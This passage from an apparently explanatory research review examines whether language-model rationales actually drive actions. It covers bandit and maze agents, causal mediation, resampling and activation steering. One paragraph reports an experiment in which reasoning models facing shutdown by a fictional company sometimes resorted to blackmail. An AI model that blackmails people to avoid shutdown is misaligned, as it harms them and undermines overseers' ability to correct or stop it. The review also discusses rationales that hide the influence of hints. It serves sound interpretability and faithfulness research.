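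An exploration bonus worked better than ordinary training. When the researchers added a reward of 1 for each button the model had not yet tried in that game, coverage rose from 50% to 70%. This shows that training can get the model to try more new buttons, but not how. Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of the rationale and the action together, so the bonus may have taught the model to argue for untried buttons, to give that argument more weight, or simply to favour colours missing from the list. All three would produce the same rise in coverage, but only the second is an increase in r for the same rationale in the simplified sum.

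## Experiments that can separate the explanations

Different causes can make a model act against its reasoning equally often. To illustrate this with an invented model, suppose that the log-odds of exploring (pressing an untried button instead of a familiar one) are s = d + r, where r is the text push toward exploring and −d is the history push against it. The table gives the probability of exploring with both pushes in place and with each one set to zero in turn.

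| Illustrative case | Text push | History push | Both in place | Without the history | Without the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selection failure | 2 | 3 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Post-hoc rationale | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Error inside the rationale | −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

All three models explore 27% of the time, so we could not tell them apart by watching ordinary games, however many they played. If we remove the reasoning text, exploration falls to 5% in the model with the action-selection failure, where the text was countering a stronger tendency to press the familiar button. Exploration stays at 27% in the model whose rationale is post hoc, and rises to 50% in the model whose text argues for the familiar button.

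A real model may also have biases that come from neither source, such as a preference for the first colour in the prompt. Researchers therefore need to measure a baseline without either source before they can interpret 50% as indifference.

### Five interventions on a bandit answer

In the room described earlier, the player has pressed red six times, green four times and blue never. The model writes out the three values, ranks blue first and presses red. In each intervention, the researcher changes part of the prompt or the answer, adds the opening of the action line and reads the model's probability for each colour. These probabilities reveal shifts that are too small to change which button the model presses. Schmied and colleagues do not report any of these interventions, so the interventions are still proposals for the bandit gap.

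Forcing the model to choose an action at successive points in its answer shows whether the calculation changes its choice. The researcher cuts a saved answer just before the rationale and after each sentence, forces a choice at each cut, and plots the log-odds of blue against red. The first cut measures the effect of the history alone. Later cuts add the averages, the infinite value and the stated conclusion. A rise from −3 to −1 would be a real effect of the text, even if the model still chose red at every cut.

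Changing only the stated conclusion tests whether it determines which button the model presses. The researcher keeps the prompt and the calculated values, then writes three versions of the concluding sentence, naming blue, green and red. This edit would be especially useful for Gemma's printed answer, which falsely concluded that green had the highest value. If the model pressed an untried button when the sentence named one, the false conclusion was what kept it from exploring. To find out where that conclusion came from, the researcher would change the values instead, for example by giving blue 0.9 rather than infinity, and let the model write its own conclusion.

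In a transplant, the researcher keeps the first game's prompt but replaces the whole rationale with one from a second game, in which green is the untried button. Choosing green then points to the influence of the transplanted text, choosing red to the rewards in the prompt, and choosing blue to a fresh calculation from the prompt. As a control, the researcher transplants a rationale that ranks blue first, also from another game, to measure the effect of borrowed text when the conclusion is unchanged. Okcu and colleagues ran transplants with matching controls in their grid world.

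The researcher can also keep the rationale and alter the history, either by deleting the rewards from the prompt or by swapping those of red and green. Because the rationale repeats some of the history, such as red's average of 0.80, one version of the test should remove those figures too. The model also has to process the old rationale again after the new prompt, which replaces its internal states at those words. Any information about the original rewards that only those states held is lost, so the test measures the influence of the rationale's words alone.

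Resampling can test whether the stated conclusion affects the action without editing the model's text. The researcher stops the answer just before the conclusion, has the model write the rest 100 times at a temperature above zero, and sorts the results by the colour each conclusion names. All 100 continuations share the same history and calculation, so only chance determines which conclusion appears, as in a randomised trial. If the model presses blue more often after concluding "blue" than after naming another colour, then that sentence, or whatever the model wrote because of it, caused the increase.

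The table gives the predictions for each explanation. If the rationale is post hoc or action selection fails, the original conclusion correctly names blue. If the error is inside the rationale, the original conclusion wrongly names red and the action follows the text.

| Intervention | Post-hoc rationale | Action-selection failure | Error inside the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the action at successive points | Log-odds of blue stay flat | They rise with the case for blue but stay below zero | They may rise with the values, then fall at the false conclusion |
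| Change only the stated conclusion | No effect | The named button gains, but naming blue is not enough | The press follows the named button, so naming blue repairs it |
| Transplant a rationale for green | Red stays ahead and green gains nothing | Green gains, though red may still win | Green wins |
| Keep the rationale, remove the rewards | Red loses its lead and blue gains no special advantage | Blue wins | Red stays ahead |
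| Resample the conclusion | The press doesn't depend on the colour named | Blue is likelier after "blue", but red is still the usual press | Most conclusions name red, and the press matches whichever colour they name |

If the rationale is strictly post-hoc, changing its text should never affect the action, so one reliable, well-controlled shift in the action is enough to reject that explanation. Finding no shift is weaker evidence, because the experiment may be too small to detect one. Mixed cases are also likely. The history may bias the rationale's conclusion towards red and then bias the action too, and the results would then fall between an action-selection failure and an error inside the rationale.

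### Edits with one correct outcome

The UCB calculation suits such experiments because a fixed rule turns the written values into the right action. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested twelve models on four tasks with the same property. In one, a model fills in a true-or-false checklist for a student's chemistry answer and adds up the marks. In another, it traces a short program and gives the output. The researchers edited the checklist or trace without changing the task, then checked whether the model's decision changed to the one the edited text implied.

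A model's agreement with its own trace poorly predicted whether it would follow an edited one. On the program task, Qwen3-235B's output matched its own trace in 74% of cases but the edited trace in only 17%. Somov and colleagues suggest that capable models compute the output directly from the program. The original trace and the output would then agree because both come from the same program.

But the main measure of this failure is too harsh. A model gets credit for an item only if its decision matches the text both before and after the edit, so the score can drop even if the edit makes the model no less consistent. On chemistry grading, Qwen3-32B matched its own checklist 85% of the time and the edited one 86% of the time. It matched both in 75% of cases, which the paper reports as a gap of 10 points.

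They also found that models were generally more likely to follow an edit that spoiled correct text than one that repaired wrong text. But the two kinds of edit were tested on different items. Only items the model had got wrong needed a repair, and those were probably harder. In the button room, researchers could make both kinds of edit to the same answer.

A model might also ignore an edit because it can't compute the resulting decision. To test this, Somov and colleagues had models pass the checklist or trace to a tool that computed the decision, and the gap nearly vanished in most cases. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness came from difficulty with the computation, although they think the tool blocked a shortcut on the program task. The tool result alone can't separate the two explanations, because a model that only has to copy its text into a tool has little opportunity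 to decide by other means.

The same problem would arise in the bandit test. A program that pressed the button with the highest value in Gemma 2 27B's calculation would usually have chosen the optimal action, but this doesn't explain why the model pressed other buttons. Difficulty is a less plausible reason there than in chemistry grading, since the last step is only to pick the largest value.

### Effects through the text and around it

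Causal mediation analysis splits a cause's effect into an indirect part that passes through an intermediate variable and a direct part that does not. In the button room, the cause is the history, the intermediate variable is the rationale, and the outcome is the button press.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied this method to chains of thought in *Making Reasoning Matter*. They edited each question in a way that could change the answer, for example by replacing Vulcan with Neptune in "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", and obtained reasoning for both versions. The indirect effect is the accuracy a model loses when it gets the original question with the reasoning for the edited one. The direct effect is the accuracy it loses when it gets the edited question with the original reasoning. The table shows both in percentage points.

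| Task | ChatGPT, indirect | ChatGPT, direct | GPT-4, indirect | GPT-4, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 15.3 | 9.1 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.3 | 1.0 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

On school mathematics, ChatGPT depended almost entirely on the written reasoning, while GPT-4 depended more on the question. On the yes-or-no questions, both depended more on the reasoning. These models are old, but the variation is a good reason not to infer r for Gemma's bandit choices from another model or task. Accuracy is also too coarse to show small shifts.

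Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measured the probability of an answer instead. Adapted to the button room, their definitions are:

direct effect = p(H₁, R₀) − p(H₀, R₀)

indirect effect = p(H₀, R₁) − p(H₀, R₀)

Here p(H, R) is the probability of choosing blue rather than red, given history H and rationale R. H₁ is the history with six rewarded presses of red, and R₁ is the rationale that ranks blue first. H₀ is a comparison history in which all three buttons have equal records, and R₀ is its rationale, which favours none of them. If blue were untried in H₀, both rationales would rank it first, and the indirect effect would be close to zero even in a model that relied heavily on the rationale.

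With the illustrative pushes of 2 and 3, the direct effect is 0.05 − 0.50 = −0.45, and the indirect effect is 0.88 − 0.50 = +0.38. The history moves the model away from blue directly and towards it through the calculation. The total effect, 0.27 − 0.50 = −0.23, does not show that these two effects oppose each other. It also differs from their sum, −0.07, because effects on probability do not add up in this model. Effects on log-odds do add up (−3 + 2 = −1), so researchers should report log-odds as well as probabilities.

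Zaman and Srivastava studied hints rather than rewards. They gave small open models a question with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and analysed rationales that did not appear to mention it. The professor's hint had a positive indirect effect in all nine combinations of model and question set, so these rationales still carried part of its influence. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for Gemma 3 4B on two question sets, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama 3 8B on two.

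A later result is closer to the knowing-doing gap. When Qwen3-32B received a hint in the prompt's metadata, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the text it wrote under the hint made the hinted answer less likely. If the hint also directly raised that answer's probability, the two effects opposed each other, as they would in an action-selection failure.

A rationale often ends by naming its answer, so the indirect effect in these figures may come mostly from the last sentence. A bandit version should measure the effect with and without the stated conclusion, to find out what the calculation contributes.

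Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced an indirect effect sentence by sentence. They chose 40 exam questions where a hint made a reasoning model at least ten percentage points more likely to give a particular wrong answer. For each question, they picked a rationale that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, added the rationale one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 continuations at each step.

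The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint biases many small choices and the text carries the bias forward. With a hint, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that it went back to check its work less. Rewards might nudge a bandit rationale in the same way. The remark "We'll explore these later" in Gemma's printed answer could be one such nudge. Comparing transplants that stop just before and just after the remark would show how much it matters.

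*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) applies mediation to internal states. The method replaces a model's states at the words of the rationale and compares the drop in performance with the drop from matched control replacements. In some cases the difference was close to zero even though the rationale looked plausible, as we would expect from a disconnected rationale. A large difference is harder to interpret because the replacement could also remove prompt information that those states carry.

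### Resampling sentences in a long rationale

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used resampling to find which sentences of a rationale influence the answer. They tested a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on ten hard mathematics problems that it solved 25–75% of the time. For each problem, they used one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 144 sentences each.

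To measure a sentence S, they had the model continue 100 times from just before S, so that it wrote a new sentence in that place, and 100 times with S kept. From the continuations without S, they used only those in which the new sentence had a different meaning, according to an automatic similarity score. They defined the importance of S as

importance = KL[ p(answer | a different sentence) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

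where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions differ, which is zero when they are identical.

Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and returned to earlier work, were more important on average than sentences that recalled facts or made calculations. Bogdan and colleagues call these influential sentences "thought anchors". As a check, they blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on each later sentence. The results agreed only modestly with those from resampling, with an average rank correlation of 0.20.

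Forced answers gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 starts with a zero in binary and that zero isn't counted, but the model started towards 20 by counting four digits for each 6. At sentence 13, it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and its expected accuracy when allowed to continue from there rose sharply. An answer forced at that point misses the improvement, because the model hasn't yet carried out the plan.

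A forced action can therefore differ from the one the model would have reached by continuing. In the button room, a model forced to act after writing the two averages might press red, but press blue once it has written the infinite value. Plotting two curves would show this difference, one for the actions forced at each cut and one for the actions the model reaches when it continues. The first shows which action the text so far supports, and the second shows which action the model is likely to end up choosing.

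Resampling can underestimate the importance of sentences that the model would write anyway. The UCB prompt requires a calculation, so if the researcher removes the line with blue's infinite value, the model will probably write it again. The line would then look unimportant even if the press depended on it. Macar and colleagues address this by resampling until the content stays out of the rest of the rationale, and they count the number of attempts.

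They applied the stricter test to four reasoning models in a scenario where a fictional company was about to shut the model down and the model sometimes resorted to blackmail. Statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly changed the outcome (a divergence of about 0.001–0.003). Planning sentences had larger effects. One rationale can evidently contain both a stated motive that has almost no influence on the action and a plan that helps produce it.

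The similarity score would need to change for the bandit task. An automatic score might treat "the highest value is green" and "the highest value is blue" as equivalent because their wording is nearly the same. Sorting the sentences by the colour they name would avoid this.

### Where interventions can mislead

An inserted sentence may work as an instruction. If a researcher adds "The correct button is blue" and the model presses blue, it may have obeyed the sentence, whether or not its own reasoning affects what it presses. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a test with this ambiguity. The researchers placed a hint inside the thinking section of three reasoning models and sampled 100 answers to each of 50 queries with and without it. A large difference between the two conditions would show that the hint affects the answers, but not whether the models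 treated it as reasoning or as an instruction.

Okcu and colleagues used two controls for their inserted sentences, a neutral sentence that named no action and a supporting sentence that named the action the model already preferred. The neutral sentence shows how much extra text alone changes the choice, but it doesn't rule out that the model is simply obeying the inserted sentence. To test for this, a researcher could put the same conclusion, "press blue", after values that rank blue first and after values that rank it last. If the conclusion increases the choice of blue equally in both cases, the model is following the sentence regardless of the calculation. If the increase is larger when the values support blue, the calculation has some influence too.

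Edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write. Macar and colleagues tested sentences expressing ideas that might deter blackmail, such as doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that they wrote themselves or borrowed from other rationales had almost no effect on the final decision, while some that the model produced when resampled at the same point eliminated blackmail entirely. If a handwritten edit doesn't change the decision, that is therefore poor evidence that the rationale was post hoc.

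The contrast was smaller in the text just after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the plan in that text shifted after 67% of resampled sentences and 62–65% of the others. Many unnatural edits therefore had an effect at first, and the model may have overridden them later.

Telling the model to trust the edited text is not a reliable substitute. Somov and colleagues told Qwen3-8B that someone might have altered its checklist and that the checklist took priority over everything else. The share of chemistry items on which the model was consistent both before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63%, but on fact-checking, the same kind of instruction lowered the share from 31% to 21%.

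Resampling avoids unnatural text but needs variety in what the model writes. If Gemma 2 27B concluded "green" in 99 of 100 continuations, the single exception would be too little evidence to show what happens after a correct conclusion. The researcher could draw thousands of samples or choose histories that lead to more varied conclusions. A higher temperature would also add variety, but the original test ran at temperature zero, so the results would describe the model under different conditions.

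Another weakness of editing internal states is that a failed edit proves little. Suppose a researcher finds a direction in Gemma's activations associated with untried buttons, adds it while the model writes its rationale, and sees no change in which button the model presses. The model may not use that information, but the edit may also have been too weak or in the wrong layer. The model may also have recovered the original information from the words, which the edit left in place.

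Comparing a targeted edit with an equally large edit in a random direction shows whether the targeted edit does more than disturb the model. Interpreting a failed edit also requires a positive control, which is an edit at the same place that is known to change the action. Okcu and colleagues had no such control for their model, and they do not treat their mostly unsuccessful edits as evidence that the information was unused. A successful edit shows that the model can respond to a change of that size, which may be much larger than any that occurs in normal play.

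## A grid-world study of belief, preference and action

Okcu and colleagues combined several of these tests in a study of one agent, OpenAI's small reasoning model gpt-oss-20b. The agent moves through a maze drawn in text on a 9×9 grid and has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move, the prompt shows the whole grid and whether the agent has the key, but not earlier moves. The model writes a rationale and then answers LEFT, RIGHT, UP or DOWN. If the agent moves into a wall, it stays in place. The main analysis covers 200 runs with 3,194 decisions, and a planning program can work out the best moves for each decision.

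*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows the model the whole grid, partly to avoid the dilemma of exploration and exploitation. The maze therefore has no equivalent of the button room's list of past rewards. This means the study can't show whether familiar rewards outweigh correct reasoning, though it can show whether a rationale influences an action at all and when the choice becomes fixed.

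In their own mazes with a key and a door, Arghal and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b always reached the goal and that 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Okcu and colleagues don't report the share of optimal moves in their runs. If it was similar, their averages over all decisions mostly describe optimal moves.

### Decoding beliefs and inferring preferences

An agent may make a bad move because it is wrong about its situation, because it prefers the wrong outcome, or because it fails to turn correct beliefs and sound preferences into the right move. To tell these causes apart, the researchers estimated beliefs and preferences separately.

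A belief here is a set of probabilities over the 142 possible situations, each a combination of the agent's position, the key and the door. The researchers trained probes to read these probabilities from the model's activations, either at the end of the prompt or at the end of the rationale. They tested the probes on situations left out of training.

| What the probe had to identify | Correct before reasoning | Correct after reasoning |
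|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

A random guess at the position would be right 2.6% of the time, so the probes found some information about it in both places. The grid is still in the prompt, where the model can look up its position as it answers, so the activations at the end of the rationale may not need to carry it. The decline after reasoning therefore doesn't mean that the model lost track of the maze.

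The researchers estimated preferences using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's values from its choices. They calculated a value for each situation from the model's activations, assuming that the agent is more likely to make a move if it leads to a situation with a higher value. They then adjusted the calculation until the values predicted the agent's moves as well as possible. They did this separately for forced actions given straight from the prompt and for actions the agent took after reasoning.

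The values poorly predicted actions in situations left out of the fitting, matching 29.2% of the forced actions and 45.2% of the actions after reasoning. A random guess among four moves would be right 25% of the time, and always guessing the most common move might do better, because the forced actions heavily favoured some directions.

The same method worked far better when the researchers fitted it to the planning program's moves. In a separate test with a four-room maze, accuracy was 45.4% for the agent's moves and 96.0% for the program's. Okcu and colleagues infer that the activations contain a clearer ordering of good and bad moves than the agent's behaviour shows. They may be right, but the program follows a fixed rule, while the agent samples its answers at a temperature of 0.7 and can act differently in the same situation, so its moves would be harder to predict even if it used everything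 in its activations.

### The belief-action gap

The belief-action gap, R, is the expected value that the agent gives up by not taking the best action under its decoded belief:

R = V(best action) − V(action taken)

Here V(a) is the average value of the situations that action a could lead to, weighted by the probabilities in the belief.

Suppose that the agent could be in either of two cells, P or Q, and that only two moves matter. The numbers are invented.

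| Move | Value if the agent is in P | Value if the agent is in Q |
|---|---|---|
| UP | 4 | 0 |
| RIGHT | 1 | 2 |

If the decoded belief gives P a probability of 90%, then UP is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6, and RIGHT is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. An agent that moves RIGHT has a gap of 3.6 − 1.1 = 2.5. An agent that moves UP has a gap of zero even if it is really in Q, because R is calculated from the decoded belief.

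The researchers also calculated I, the value of perfect information, which is the agent's expected gain from learning its situation before it moved. In the example, an agent that knew its cell would go UP in P and RIGHT in Q, which is worth 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 on average. So I is 3.8 − 3.6 = 0.2.

The next table gives the averages in the real data. Entropy measures how widely the belief spreads over possible situations, so higher entropy means a less precise belief.

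| Decisions | R before → after reasoning | I before → after | Entropy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,194 | 0.467 → 0.268 | 0.214 → 0.314 | 1.494 → 2.085 |
| 2,465 where every probe was right both times | 0.514 → 0.288 | 0.163 → 0.266 | 1.106 → 1.811 |
| 762 in situations new to the probes | 0.316 → 0.199 | 0.384 → 0.472 | 2.788 → 3.020 |

Across all decisions, R fell by 43%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make an action more consistent with the agent's belief without making the belief more precise.

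But a less precise belief can lower R by itself. Suppose the belief in the example changes from 90% for P to 50%, and the agent still moves RIGHT. UP is now worth 2.0 and RIGHT 1.5, so R drops from 2.5 to 0.5 while I rises from 0.2 to 1.0. R fell and I rose in the real data too, but in the example this happens without any change in the agent's move. Across all the real decisions, about half of the drop in R (0.100 of 0.199) reappears as a rise in I. In the situations new to the probes, about three-quarters of the drop does. The sum of R and I also fell in the real data, but it falls in the example too, from 2.7 to 1.5.

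Another problem is that the researchers fitted the values separately before and after reasoning. When the values predict the agent's moves better, its move is more often the one with the highest value, so R is smaller. The drop in R could therefore come from a better fit, a less certain belief or better-chosen actions. Scoring the forced action and the final action against the same belief and the same values would isolate the effect of better-chosen actions.

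R also measures something different from the gap in the bandit test. The values come from the agent's own choices, so an agent that consistently made the same mistake could have a small R. The formula doesn't use the conclusion of the rationale, whereas in the bandit test Gemma 2 27B had written down which button came first.

An earlier study, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), didn't have to infer the models' values because it used games whose payoffs are in the prompt. It decoded three models' beliefs about how an opponent would play and calculated the best response to each belief. These responses would have earned more than the models' own play in about 95% of repeated two-player games. This is firmer evidence that models don't make full use of information that a probe can find. However, the models were instructed to give only the letter of their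 action, so the result concerns choices made without a written rationale.

### How the choice forms during reasoning

Okcu and colleagues tracked how the agent's choice formed during its reasoning. They took 1,276 decisions from 95 runs, cut each rationale at up to 80 points and forced an action at each one. The probability of the move the agent eventually made averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the rationale and 0.92 over the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled.

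| Event | Median position in the rationale |
|---|---|
| The text first mentions a candidate move | 0.30 |
| Commitment point (the forced action no longer changes) | 0.49 |
| The final move's probability stays above 0.8 from here on | 0.65 |

The preference settled about halfway through, roughly where Scalena and colleagues found that this model settles on its answers to questions. A median of 524 tokens followed the commitment point.

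The concluding sentence came later still. The researchers identified a sentence that explicitly concluded in favour of the final move in 753 decisions. In all but one of these (99.87%), the preference had settled before that sentence, by a median of 523 tokens. A sentence such as "so I should go up" therefore almost never establishes the agent's lasting preference for UP.

The preference may still have depended on the text. Only 37% of decisions had settled before the rationale first mentioned a candidate move, so in most cases the model had already written about possible moves before its decision settled. The measure also tends to place the conclusion late, because a sentence counts as the conclusion only if no later sentence mentions a different move.

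A model can reach its commitment point early while still being uncertain. If the prompt alone slightly favours RIGHT and the preference never changes, the commitment point is at the start, however low the initial probability. This may explain part of the difference between directions. In decisions that ended in RIGHT, the probability of RIGHT was 0.66 before any reasoning, and the median commitment point was 0.39. For DOWN, the figures were 0.14 and 0.61. The gap between the commitment point and the point where the probability stays above 0.8 also suggests that some of the later text strengthened a preference that was still weak.

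After the commitment point, the rationales described the grid less and worked on the problem more. A model sorted the sentences of 1,004 rationales by their function. Before the commitment point, 68% of sentences described the grid and 25% worked on the problem. Afterwards, 29% described the grid and 45% worked on the problem. Both changes were larger than ordinary progress through a rationale would explain. Much of the text that looks like working out the move therefore came after the model already preferred that move, as we would expect if the reasoning there were post hoc. That text could also be a real check that usually confirmed the first choice.

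Reasoning models do not always settle on a decision halfway through their reasoning. In arithmetic, *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports that models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, became less accurate partway through the rationale, and settled on an answer only near its end. The decisions in *Why2Speak* also formed late.

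### Changes of preference without changes of belief

If the agent changed its mind because it had corrected a mistake about the maze, its beliefs should change at the same time as its preference. To check this, Okcu and colleagues cut off the rationales for 46 decisions after each sentence and asked the model six questions: whether there was a wall in each of the four directions, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open.

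The accuracy of the answers was 82.8% before the commitment point and 83.0% from then on. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of these cases. In 161 cases the preference switched from an optimal to a suboptimal move, and in 66 of those all six answers stayed correct.

So the agent can come to prefer a worse move while still answering correctly about its immediate surroundings. This could be an ordinary reasoning error rather than a failure to act on knowledge, because the six questions don't cover much of what a good move depends on, including the route to the key or the goal. A model that planned a bad route in its rationale could answer all six correctly and then prefer the wrong move.

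The answers were still relevant to the choice. The researchers tried to use the model's progress and confidence to predict when a good preference would turn bad within the next three sentences. Adding the answers raised the score from 0.273 to 0.334, compared with 0.066 for random guessing.

The study's closest example of a knowing-doing gap is three decisions in which the agent walked into a wall. When the researchers asked, the model correctly said that a wall blocked its chosen direction. But they asked in a separate run, so the model may not have retrieved this fact when it made the move. They also don't report what the three rationales concluded. If a rationale overlooked the wall, the agent may have just followed that rationale.

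### Changing the text and changing the activations

The interventions provide stronger evidence about the rationale's influence. In the first, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the rationale from another decision that had ended in a different move, then made the model choose an action. They made 396 of these pairs and cut the rationales off about 10%, 50% or 90% of the way through.

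At all three cuts, the model mostly followed the borrowed text. It gave the move from the borrowed rationale an average probability of 0.60–0.67, and the agent's original move from that prompt 0.13–0.17. The model could still read the correct grid in the prompt, which contradicted the borrowed text about the agent's situation, but the text had more influence on its move. Instructing the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning moved the action to the intended target in only 1% of cases.

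The prompt still had some effect. With borrowed text from 90% of the way through, the model's top choice matched the rationale's move in 68.9% of the mismatched pairs, compared with 98.5% of control pairs in which the prompt and the rationale agreed.

The result for the earliest cut is puzzling. In unedited rationales, the final move had an average probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of the text, but a borrowed opening of about that length gave its move a probability of at least 0.60. The researchers don't explain the difference. The pairs may have included many decisions that settled early, or many that ended in RIGHT, which the model favours anyway. The later cuts are therefore better evidence that the text itself changed the action.

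The second intervention added one sentence to an unfinished rationale, asserting without a reason that the model's second-favourite move was correct. The table covers the 201 cases in which the agent did not end up making that move.

| Probability of the agent's eventual move before the insertion | Forced action switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
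| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence that named no move changed the preferred action in 9.6% of the 240 rationales. A sentence favouring the model's current choice raised that choice's average probability from 0.757 to 0.989.

The inserted sentence may have worked as an instruction, as any inserted conclusion might. The researchers also forced the action immediately afterwards, so the model could not check the claim against the grid. In normal play it might have corrected the error and returned to its first choice. The switching rates show how strongly the latest sentence can affect an immediate answer, but they probably overstate how often a single false sentence would change the move at the end of a full rationale.

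Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited them at up to the last 12 tokens before the forced action, where a probe could predict fairly well how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction of equal size. Replacing all the activations in this window with those from another rationale produced that rationale's move in 20.8% of cases.

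Okcu and colleagues take the contrast between text and activations as a sign that being able to read information with a probe does not guarantee being able to control the action by editing that information. However, the two kinds of intervention were not equally strong. The inserted sentence explicitly named a move, while the activation edits covered only a tiny part of the reasoning, since the median rationale had 1,480 tokens, and the model could still draw on all the earlier text.

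The model, gpt-oss-20b, may also be hard to steer. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some parts of its network. Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict its tool calls from its activations before it began to reason, but they left it out of their steering experiments because this design needs a different steering technique. Sobotka and colleagues tried to steer the same model's beliefs about an opponent's cards in a simplified poker game, but the change in its play was no better than chance.

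### Influential text and early commitment

In the interventions, both borrowed and inserted text changed this agent's action, which is evidence against a purely post-hoc rationale. In most of the mismatched pairs, the text affected the action more than the prompt did.

Half of a typical rationale came after the preferred move had settled, which seems to support the opposite reading. Once the final move's probability was above 0.9, the preference changed again in only 8.9% of cases. But inserting a single contrary sentence still switched the forced action in 62.5% of cases where the probability was 0.95 or more, so the model was still responding to text. The later text may usually leave the choice unchanged because it seldom argues for a different move.

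The second half of such a rationale may repeat and justify a choice that the first half produced, so someone who reads only the conclusion to predict or explain a move would miss the part that led to it.

The results don't show an action-selection failure either, because they include no clear case of the agent acting against a correct rationale. The researchers looked for concluding sentences that named the move the agent made, and found them in 59% of the decisions. The other 41% could include contradictions or rationales with no clear conclusion. The paper doesn't count how often the agent acted against its own stated conclusion, a figure that would connect this study to the gap in the button room.

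Okcu and colleagues are cautious about how far their findings extend. They tested one model in one fixed maze where every move has a predictable result. Their probes show what a classifier can decode, which may differ from what the model believes, and the values they infer may not be the model's true values. They describe the three wall cases as illustrative, and limit the negative steering results to the layers and edits they tried. They write that their measurements separate whether information is available from whether the model acts consistently, "without by themselves identifying the cause of each failure".
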